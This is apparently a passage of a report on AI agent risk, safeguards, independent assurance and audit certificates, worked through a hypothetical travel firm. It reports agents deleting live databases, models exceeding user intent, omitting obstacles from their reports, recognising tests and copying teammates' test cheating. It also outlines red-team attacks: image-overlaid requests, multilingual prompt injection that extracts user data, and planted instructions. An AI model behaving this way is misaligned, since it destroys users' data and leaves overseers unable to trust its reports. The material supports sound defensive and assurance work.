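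Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. PocketOS started to rebuild records by hand, and Railway eventually recovered the data. Both this case and Replit's are known largely from the founders' own accounts. They show which missing safeguards let a single command reach live data, but not how often agents cause such incidents.

### Do newer models overstep less?

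In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate for any type of misbehaviour at about 0.25% of tasks, in a simulation that used real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. A company that gave such an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect two or three incidents of that type daily.

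GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of difficult business situations in which a model might delete data, expose confidential information or share a dashboard too widely. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the announcement doesn't give the absolute rate, which could be 5% or 0.05%. The improvement was smaller in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

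In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the next two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is wary even of the good results because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It may therefore behave worse in real work than it did in the tests.

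For Ternwick, an omission could do as much harm as a wrong refund. If the agent can't open three customers' attachments but reports that it has dealt with the whole mailbox, nobody will follow up those three requests. Ternwick should have ordinary software count the requests that arrived, the refunds that went out and the replies that customers received, and list any mismatches.

### How one agent's shortcut can spread

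Testing agents one at a time can miss problems that arise when they share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Its instructions were not to use any trick to pass the test, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required, for example, counted as cheating. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

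| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before the record had any entries | 33% |
| In a team whose record held only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record held an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

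Vaid traced the surprising 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 82% still cheated if the record had labelled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had left the cheat unlabelled. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record). This difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

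The experiments show that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary office work. Every task was a programming problem that no honest program could pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four in five of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Even in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

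A customer-service system could easily have a similar flaw. Suppose Ternwick runs several agents that share a log, and the software marks a complaint "resolved" as soon as an agent replies. If one agent sends an empty apology, the log will record it as a success. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Ternwick could have a clerk check a sample of replies before the software marks any of the complaints resolved.

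### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

Separating test and live systems lets an agent make its mistakes on copies. The agent's test account must not be able to reach the live system, and Ternwick should search the test system for stray passwords and tokens, because PocketOS's agent found one.

An agent should have only the access it needs (the rule of least privilege), and that access should also expire. If the agent's token stops working after an hour, anyone who later finds the token in an old file can't use it.

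A spending cap limits the damage from repeated errors. It belongs in the payment software, where the agent cannot change it. That software should also refuse to pay the same refund twice, because an agent may well resend a command that gets no reply.

A company can make some of an agent's actions reversible by delaying them. Deleted complaints can go to a folder that the agent cannot empty, and refunds can wait an hour before the bank receives them. Emails are harder to undo, so a short delay before sending is more useful than an apology afterwards.

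Backups protect against deletion only if the agent cannot delete them too. Ternwick should keep a copy under a separate account and practise restoring it to a spare machine. Lemkin had to find out during an emergency whether his rollback worked. A 30-hour restore may also be too slow for a company whose customers are at the airport.

An action log should come from the tools, not the model, and record each command, the time, the account used and the result. Ternwick can then find all 18 wrong Lisbon refunds even if the agent's summary omits them.

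### People who approve without reading

Requiring a person's approval would have stopped both deletions if the person had understood the request and refused it. People who see many such requests often let them through. In Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, users clicked past 70% of Chrome's security-certificate warnings and 33% of Firefox's. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts.

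The pattern seems to hold for agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of requests for permission. People who approve requests that often may start doing it out of habit, but the rate doesn't prove they were careless. Most of the requests may have been harmless, just as doctors often have good reason to override an alert.

A second model can take over some of this checking. OpenAI found that extra confirmation and automated review improved results for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Anthropic's tests, its automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

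Ternwick should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only where a mistake would be expensive or permanent. If a clerk has to approve 200 refunds a day at two minutes each, the work takes nearly seven hours, and the clerk will soon start skimming. Approving five large refunds a day would take ten minutes. The approval screen should show the booking, the amount paid and the amount already refunded, taken directly from the booking system. A summary written by the agent could leave out the obstacle the clerk needs to know about.

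### The most that the refund agent can lose

Suppose Ternwick's payment software lets the agent pay up to £1,000 per refund and £6,000 per calendar day. Larger refunds go to a clerk. At 9 a.m. on each working day, another clerk compares the agent's refunds with the bookings and stops the agent if something is wrong. The largest loss from automatic refunds is then:

daily limit × number of calendar days on which the agent can pay before somebody stops it

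If a fault begins just after Monday's check, the agent can spend Monday's £6,000 and then another £6,000 between midnight and 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The largest loss is therefore £12,000, twice the daily limit. Over a bank-holiday weekend, if a fault begins after Friday's check, the agent can spend five days' limits, or £30,000, before Tuesday's check.

Ternwick can reduce both figures to £6,000 if the software pays refunds only on working days and only after the morning check, though some customers will then wait until Tuesday for their money. The £1,000 limit doesn't change the total, but the agent has to make at least six wrong payments to reach £6,000, which gives an automatic alert some chance of working first.

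These limits don't cover refunds that a clerk approves. Ten careless approvals averaging £2,000 would cost £20,000, so clerk-approved refunds need their own daily limit. If an airline collapses and hundreds of customers are owed money, a manager can raise the limits for that day.

The £6,000 covers only refunds. If the agent also cancels a valid booking in August, the hotel may resell the room within minutes, and a replacement could cost far more than the original holiday. Ternwick should let the agent prepare cancellations but have a person confirm them with the customer.

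## What does an independent expert examine, step by step?

An insurer considering cover for Ternwick's refund agent may not want to take the company's word that its losses stop at £6,000, and can ask for independent assurance instead. Accountants have given independent opinions for decades, and ISAE 3000, their international standard for reports on anything other than past financial accounts, sets out what such a review needs. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that reviews of AI systems should follow the same standard. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells such reviews, but the elements the standard requires are well established.

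| Element | In a review of the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Responsible company | Ternwick, which runs the agent |
| Independent assessor | A firm that had no part in building or running it |
| People who rely on the report | The insurer |
| Subject | The agent as it runs now, with one particular model, system prompt and set of tools |
| Criteria | Written requirements that the agent either meets or doesn't |
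| Evidence | Settings, logs, interviews and test results |
| Conclusion | The assessor's opinion on whether the agent meets the criteria |

The criteria are the hardest part. They must be specific enough for an assessor to check, such as that the agent never refunds more than £1,000 without a clerk, pays only the card used for the booking, and decides at least 98% of ordinary requests correctly. "The agent is safe" is too vague to check. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. These three are incomplete because they don't cover the emails the agent sends.

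Recognised bodies have published few criteria for how an AI system should behave, so assessors mostly have to write their own. According to Brown, this happened when the EU's Digital Services Act required independent audits of very large online platforms. Each audit firm had to develop its own standard, and the firms could judge whether a platform had followed its procedures but struggled to judge what its algorithms did. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Until such standards are in use, the insurer should read a report's criteria before its conclusion, because two favourable reports may be based on very different tests.

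### How assurance differs from advice and testing

A consultant who advises Ternwick to lower its refund limit is helping Ternwick, not giving the insurer an opinion it can rely on. Ternwick's developers may test the agent thoroughly, but they are checking their own work. An assessor can use their results as evidence but has to examine and judge them.

A penetration test looks for ways into a network or program, and it remains necessary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing AI product with an outdated component that could let an attacker access internal systems through a malicious video file. A good penetration test should find a flaw like that, but it would not normally check whether the product states falsehoods or follows instructions in an email.

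People also disagree about what "assurance" means. Brown uses it to mean a formal opinion that others can rely on. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it to mean a process in which the assessor works with the company throughout a system's life and recommends improvements. This process may produce a better system, but an assessor who helped to design a safeguard is no longer a neutral judge of it. Ternwick should decide which kind of assurance it is buying before the work starts.

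### The review from start to finish

| Step | Evidence the assessor should see | Sign of a weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written list of the systems, versions, uses and criteria | It covers "the company's AI", or only the provider's model |
| Inventory | Lists of data stores, tools and accounts, checked against other records | The assessor accepts the developers' list |
| Threats | The worst outcomes, ranked with the staff who would have to deal with them | Every client gets the same checklist |
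| Access | The system prompt, settings, logs and a faithful test copy | The assessor sees only slides and a demonstration |
| Safeguards | Live settings and a sample of records | The assessor reads only policies |
| Red-teaming | Full transcripts, the number of attempts and what the testers knew | The report gives a success rate and nothing else |
| Reliability | Real tasks, marked by people who know the work | The only result is a score on a public test |
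| Report | Every serious failure, and everything that the assessor didn't test | It mentions no failures and no limits |
| Repair and retest | Records of each change, and results on new tests | The assessor reruns only the tests that failed |

### Finding out what there is to test

Even an impressive report on the provider's model can't cover Ternwick's system prompt, its documents or the permissions it gave the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits.

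The guidelines are most useful for taking inventory of the tools connected to an AI system. The auditor first obtains a complete list and compares it with other records, such as architecture diagrams and permission settings, then sorts the tools by the harm they could do and examines a sample. Suppose Ternwick's developers list four tools for the refund agent, but the payment company's records show five active tokens. The fifth, which an auditor relying only on the developers' list would miss, may be a leftover from an early test, like the token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

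Next, the assessor chooses which threats to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. At Ternwick, the assessor might start with "a stranger receives money" and trace the routes to it, including a planted instruction, a false story about a cancelled flight and a forged receipt. An assessor who started with a list of famous attacks could spend a week on text disguised in obscure encodings, which a small model may not even be able to decode, and never try the forged receipt.

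### What interviews can reveal

Documents rarely explain why a company built a system or whether staff use it as intended, so an assessor also has to ask people. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for this. The assessor identifies the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and those it affects, then asks them about each stage of its life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch.

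The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents, and grades each topic twice on a four-level scale, once for how the team worked and once for the result. The grades are separate because how carefully a team works doesn't always determine how good its system is.

The researchers tried the method twice, in interviews of one to two hours. They spoke to four people about a tool that a large private firm had used to label business documents and had since retired, and to seven about a system that a public agency was still testing for allocating housing assistance. The interviews uncovered problems that no test of a model would reveal. The document tool was built because of pressure to be seen doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A member of the housing staff wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had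 no way to find out.

Six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit then assessed the method in separate interviews. Most thought it was comprehensive, but one found it too high-level and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review.

This is thin evidence for the method as a whole. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. More importantly, they collected no data, performance results or documents in either trial, so they tried the interviews but not the examination of the system itself. Under their own grading scheme, a real review with so little material would presumably receive the lowest grade, "inadequate access". They call their findings exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work.

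### Getting access

Testers often lack the access they need. In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot in which 16 specialist firms tested generative AI applications for 17 organisations, including banks, hospitals and an airport. AI Verify Foundation, the government-backed non-profit that ran the pilot, lists the testers' difficulties in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). In five of the 17 cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules restricted testing, sometimes by keeping testers from the system prompt or even the application. Five cases had problems with the connection to the application, such as slow responses. In four, the testers couldn't get detailed records of what the application did between receiving a question and answering it.

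An assessor can't safely try to steal money from Ternwick's live bank account, so they need a test copy of the refund agent. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends a copy that is isolated from the live system but has the same tools, filters and memory. The assessor should compare the two before testing. If the copy uses a newer model or lacks the daily payment limit, the assessor is testing a different system from the one customers use.

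### Inspecting the safeguards

Some safeguards behave the same way every time. If the payment software is supposed to refuse any automatic refund above £1,000, the assessor can request £1,000 and £1,001, read the rule in the live settings, and check who has permission to change it. Trying £1,001 another 300 times would add very little, so the assessor should spend that time testing other ways around the limit, such as two refunds of £600 for one booking.

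A model's behaviour varies, so the assessor has to measure how often any safeguard that depends on the model works. For example, one item in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines covers making the model distinguish instructions from data. The auditor checks for markers around the user's text, then tests whether the user can override the system prompt. No marker guarantees that the model will make this distinction, so a report that only marks the item "passed" is misleading. The report should state how many override attempts were made and how many succeeded.

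For most other items, the guidelines direct auditors to look for records. Auditors can ask for samples of system prompts, configuration files and the tickets that record each change. They check whether the company knows which model version it is running, whether it can return to an earlier one, and whether anyone watches for unapproved AI tools. They also check that the company red-teams its input and output filters and then improves them.

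These items show an assessor where to look, but they seldom specify what result is good enough. A company's filter could have a policy, an owner and an annual review and still miss most attacks. A good result in one company also doesn't carry over to another. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* reports that, after an outside test of a customer-service chatbot, the developers concluded that filters cannot be "copy-pasted" between settings. Their filter had to cover religious and royal sensitivities that a filter for Ternwick would not.

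### Attacking the system

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked as well as or better than mathematically optimised attacks. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request was typed, but often complied when the same words were overlaid on a picture. If Ternwick's agent reads photographs of receipts, an assessor should try writing instructions on one.

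The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation that a test of the model alone would have missed, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. Another injection made the system write a program that used those functions, and running it let the team extract private user data.

The team also poses as ordinary users, including people in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. Software helps the team try thousands of variations, but people still have to decide which harms matter and judge answers on specialised subjects such as medicine.

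These lessons come from wide experience, but Microsoft was testing its own products, so this was not independent assurance. The paper gives no failure rates that a buyer could use for comparison, and the products date from 2024 or earlier.

An assessor also has to check how the testers counted their successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that the text-matching scorers in most such tools detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on Ternwick's assistant really succeed. The scorer will find 18 of them, miss two, and wrongly flag 294 of the other 980 answers, so only about 6% of the reported successes will be real.

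A person should therefore read every reported success that affects the conclusion, and a sample of the reported failures. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". If a report states only that experts "red-teamed the system", the insurer cannot tell whether red-teaming was treated that way.

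### Testing ordinary work

Most of Ternwick's customers aren't attackers, so the assessor also has to find out how often the systems get everyday tasks right. The organisations in the Singapore pilot worried most about inaccurate answers. Few of the testers used public tests, except to check for harmful content, because no public test contains a company's own refund rules.

Finding suitable test questions was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Experts often had to add the correct answers to old records, and some records contained personal data. Many testers instead wrote artificial questions, which are easy to produce in bulk but may be tidier than what real people type. Ternwick could give its assessor a random sample of last year's questions with the names removed. Experienced clerks, not the developers, should write the correct answers.

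Someone then has to mark the test results. In the pilot, 14 testers used a language model as a judge and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the model's marking. Even a careful judge can use the wrong measure. One participant, Changi General Hospital, uses AI to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. If every fact counts equally, a summary could score highly despite giving the wrong number of polyps, an error that might make it useless. A refund letter could likewise score highly for its tone but state the wrong amount.

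The hospital's testers also checked the model's intermediate steps. They compared the facts the model had extracted with an expert's list, and used ordinary software to work out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guidelines. This can reveal when a correct recommendation rests on a wrong fact, an error that may lead to a wrong recommendation for the next patient. For agents, Singapore AISI recommends comparing what the agent did with what it reported doing. At Ternwick, that would catch an agent that reports it has finished a mailbox after failing to open three attachments.

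Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. A medium-sized company could therefore manage an outside test. It is less clear whether testing makes systems safer, because the organisers deliberately did not ask for the results and can't report how many applications failed or improved. The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* counts 30 applications tested so far.

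### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the assessor puts 300 randomly chosen customer questions to Ternwick's public assistant, and it answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. The assessor can find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%

This is the 95% upper limit. An assistant that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. For any run with no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

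| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small tests can miss faults. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by a Singapore government agency, suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That many may reveal a common fault, but an assistant that passes all 50 could still get one in every 17 answers wrong.

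Even specialists can miscalculate how many prompts a test needs. In the Singapore pilot report, a testing company claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA's guide repeats the figure. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the average error rate across all questions. If 3% of customers ask about passports or visas, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine such questions. Even if all nine answers are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that subject is 28%, which is too high to be useful when one mistake can cost £5,000. The assessor should draw a separate, larger sample of passport and visa questions. Rewording 30 questions ten times each is not a substitute, because those 300 trials are not independent.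 If the assistant knows the 30 rules, it will probably pass nearly all the variations, and the assessor will learn little about the other rules.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test run without failures favours a safer system over one that fails twice as often. After 520 clean trials, the evidence favours a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by nearly 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur argues that for even rarer failures, no set of test questions of practical size can provide enough evidence. A company then has to rely on other safeguards, such as software that makes the harmful action impossible.

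### Attackers, updates and models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that future use will resemble the test, but a determined attacker will deliberately try something different. The 720 clean tests of Claude Code's safety check gave an upper limit of about 0.4% on its failure rate, but only for attacks like those in the test, and Johann Rehberger got through with a different attack.

A skilled red team gives better evidence than a longer list of old attacks. Kaur, who works for a security vendor, illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a team can break 90% of badly protected systems but only 10% of well-protected ones. If it fails to break Ternwick's system, the odds that the system is well protected rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of exposing a badly protected system and a 0.05% chance of exposing a well-protected one, would need about 4,400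 clean results to match that.

If the team could break 85% of the well-protected systems too, its failure to break this one would raise the odds that it is well protected only one and a half times. So a high success rate is a poor reason to hire a red team, unless the team also fails against strong defences. Few teams know their true success rates, but Ternwick can secretly put a known weakness into the test copy and see whether the testers find it.

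A clean result also applies only to the version the assessor tested. If the provider replaces the model in April, the 300 correct answers from March came from a system that is no longer in use. The new model may well be better on average but still make a mistake on a refund rule that the old one got right. A new system prompt, document or tool can have the same effect.

Finally, a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Running more tests doesn't solve this. If the model behaves cautiously whenever it notices a test, even 3,000 trials in which it does so won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

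An assessor can make tests harder to recognize by using real customers' wording, including their spelling mistakes, and realistic bookings rather than ones under the name "Test User". They can also send test questions through the live website at ordinary times and compare the results with a sample of real conversations. If the assistant makes noticeably more mistakes with real customers than in the tests, the insurer should rely on the results from the real conversations.

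### Report, repair and retest

The report has to let a reader connect the conclusion to the evidence. It should identify the versions and dates, list the criteria, describe each serious failure and state what the assessor could not examine. The first of Kim and colleagues' four possible overall grades is "inadequate access", which is useful because it lets an assessor decline to judge. Without it, an assessor who never saw the system prompt might feel pressure to write something reassuring.

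The criteria should list in advance the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. Singapore AISI advises companies to fix those and test again until the problem is gone, whatever the average score. For Ternwick, a single payment to a stranger's account would require a fix and a retest. For less serious errors, the institute suggests comparing the system with an earlier version or with people doing the same job.

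Ternwick, not the assessor, should make the repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for a plan to correct each finding and evidence that it was corrected. If Ternwick postpones a repair, someone has to formally accept the remaining risk, and the auditor checks the record of that acceptance. An unexplained gap between the number of findings and repairs is worth asking about.

Suppose the first test of the assistant finds 12 wrong answers in 300, and Ternwick corrects the documents behind them. If the assistant then gets all 12 questions right, this shows only that Ternwick fixed the errors it knew about, so the assessor should also draw 300 new questions. If three of the new answers are wrong, the assistant has probably improved a good deal, although its true error rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The assessor should also write new versions of the planted instructions, because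 a filter may now block only the exact wording used in the first test.

A repair can also cause new faults. For example, a stricter filter may stop planted instructions but also block customers who write in Polish. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. The assessor should also rerun some of the tests the system passed the first time.

The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, as well as after significant changes. Because the model may change several times in a year, Ternwick can keep a private set of questions and rerun it whenever the model, system prompt or documents change. This takes little time once the marking is set up. Ternwick should replace some of the questions each time, so that its developers don't gradually tune the assistant to the test. The assessor needs to return when the agent gets a new power,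 such as cancelling bookings, because earlier tests could not have covered it.

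## Which reports and certificates can a company obtain, and what does each one show?

Ternwick's insurer wants evidence about the refund agent, and Ternwick wants evidence from the vendor of its staff chatbot. Accountants, certification bodies and security firms sell reports and certificates that might provide it. These differ in how much work supports their conclusions, and only some involve testing the model.

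### Three levels of conclusion

Suppose Ternwick claims that a clerk approved every refund above £1,000 last year. *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) explains the three ways an accountant can respond to that claim under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

| Service | Assurance | What the accountant might report |
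|---|---|---|
| Examination | Reasonable | In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects |
| Review | Limited | We are not aware of any material change that the claim needs |
| Agreed-upon procedures | None | We checked 40 refunds above £1,000, and 39 had a clerk's approval |

CAQ (2022), an American body that speaks for audit firms, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, the same level an auditor reaches on a company's accounts. A review involves less work. With agreed-upon procedures, the accountant reports the facts and leaves the reader to judge them. ISAE 3000, the international standard, also distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance.

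GAO's *Chapter 7*, part of the US government's auditing standards, says that auditors who carry out the two cheaper services don't do enough work to develop the recommendations common in other audits. If Ternwick wants a list of recommended fixes, it should ask for a different service.

The level of assurance describes how sure the accountant is that Ternwick met the criteria, not how demanding those criteria are. The words "in all material respects" also allow for small errors. An accountant might consider three unapproved refunds in 2,000 immaterial, while the insurer might care about a single one, so the insurer should ask what threshold the accountant used.

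A company also needs a reasonable basis for its own claim. In the Journal's worked example, a day care centre advertises that it exceeds the legal requirements and wants a report to prove it. Its managers lack a reasonable basis for the claim, so the accountant can't examine or review it, and they use agreed-upon procedures instead. Ternwick would face the same problem if it claimed that its assistant answers 98% of questions correctly without having measured this. For some subjects, though not for compliance with regulations, the standards also allow a direct examination, in which the accountant does the measuring.

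### Well designed, or shown to work?

Ternwick requires a clerk to compare the agent's refunds with the bookings every working morning. An assessor can check whether this safeguard is sensible and in place on a given day, or whether the clerk made these comparisons throughout the past six months.

AICPA's type 1 and type 2 reports on service companies reflect this difference. Both cover the design of the safeguards, but only a type 2 report gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, according to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A type 2 report also describes each of the auditor's tests and its result. A type 1 report omits the tests and results, so it could present a safeguard as well designed even if staff stopped using it a week later.

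A type 2 report has limits too. If an auditor picks 25 mornings at random and finds a signed check for each, the clerk may still have skipped others. Had the clerk skipped 5% of mornings, the auditor would still have had a 28% chance of picking none of them. A signature also doesn't prove that the clerk would have noticed a wrong refund. And the report only covers a past period. Vendors often write their own letter to cover the months since then, but no auditor vouches for it.

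### Five kinds of proof compared

| Proof | What the assessor examines | Is the model's behaviour tested? | How long it stays current | Routes to harm it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 2 | A service company's safeguards for security and, if it chooses, four other subjects | Not normally | It covers a past period of up to about a year | Planted instructions, wrong output, deliberate misuse, unsafe actions by agents |
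| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Not normally | Three years, with yearly checks | It should address all six in policies but measures none |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the safeguards around it | Yes | A year, with quarterly retesting | Secrets that staff type into other tools |
| Accountant's AI attestation | Whatever the agreed criteria cover | Only if the criteria require it | It applies to the date or period in the report | Any route that the criteria leave out |
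| Red-team report | How one version of a system stands up to attack | Yes | Until the model, system prompt, documents or tools change | Secrets typed in and, often, wrong output and agents' own mistakes |

None of the five covers an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot through a personal account. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, because an auditor might ask for Ternwick's policy on such tools.

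### What a SOC 2 report covers

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report covers the safeguards of a company that provides services to others, such as the vendor of Ternwick's staff chatbot. The vendor can choose one or more of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor compares the vendor's safeguards with the promises it has made to customers. If the vendor never promised accurate answers, the auditor has little reason to test for them.

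For the staff chatbot, a good type 2 report can show how the vendor protects the text that Ternwick's employees type and whether the vendor restricts access to stored chats, but not whether Ternwick left a salary file open to everyone.

Processing integrity seems to cover wrong output, because AICPA defines it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized". An auditor could apply that definition to an agent's refunds. But many buyers receive a report that covers only security, so Ternwick should check which subjects the vendor chose to include.

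The report may also leave out the model provider. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a document on the US Department of Labor's website, explains that a vendor can include its subcontractors or "carve out" their services. If the vendor carves out the model provider, the report doesn't examine that provider's safeguards, and Ternwick needs a separate report on them.

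AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system, such as customers and prospective customers. Ternwick will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read one. A vendor may instead offer its SOC 3 report, a public version that contains the auditor's opinion but not the tests. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* notes that the word "compliance" never appears in SOC 2 examinations, so a badge reading "SOC 2 compliant" does not replace the report.

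A SOC 2 report on Ternwick's own systems would not suit it well, because it sells holidays to the public. Any organisation can obtain a SOC for Cybersecurity report, which also covers safeguards that outside firms run. But that report uses the same security criteria as SOC 2 and would be equally weak on hallucinations and planted instructions.

### Did SOC 2 lack criteria for AI?

In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance stated that SOC 2 had no AI-specific criteria. AICPA's texts support this. The criteria date from 2017 and cover general subjects, such as who can access a system, how the company approves changes and how it manages suppliers. EY (2022) notes that AICPA's 2022 update to the accompanying guidance left the criteria unchanged and only added "points of focus", which describe what an auditor might look for under each criterion.

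The general criteria still apply to AI systems. When auditors examine how a vendor approves changes, they can ask who is allowed to edit the system prompt, and when they examine access, they can check the tokens an agent uses. But nothing in the criteria would lead them to test the system with a planted instruction.

In October 2026, AICPA proposed a revision to the SOC 2 criteria that would address some AI risks. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November AICPA also proposed changes to the rules for how a company describes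 its system.

The revision may change less than the list suggests. Under the existing criteria, auditors don't have to assess whether a company addresses each point of focus. If that stays the same, two vendors could both receive favourable reports under the new criteria even if only one had tested for prompt manipulation.

If AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. A vendor that waits for the deadline and then reports on a full year might not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029. Until then, Ternwick can ask its vendor which AI safeguards the auditor tested and look for those tests in the report.

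### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to choose AI, assess its risks and correct problems. A certification body's auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks records. If Ternwick has listed planted instructions as a risk, named someone to manage it and recorded a yearly review, the auditor may well be satisfied, even if the refund agent would still obey instructions planted in an email.

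The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, so a company can keep it through many changes of model. That is reasonable for a certificate about management, but it makes it poor evidence about any one system. Buyers should also read the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only one product or one office. The certifiers are fairly new to this work. ANAB, an American body that checks certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba.

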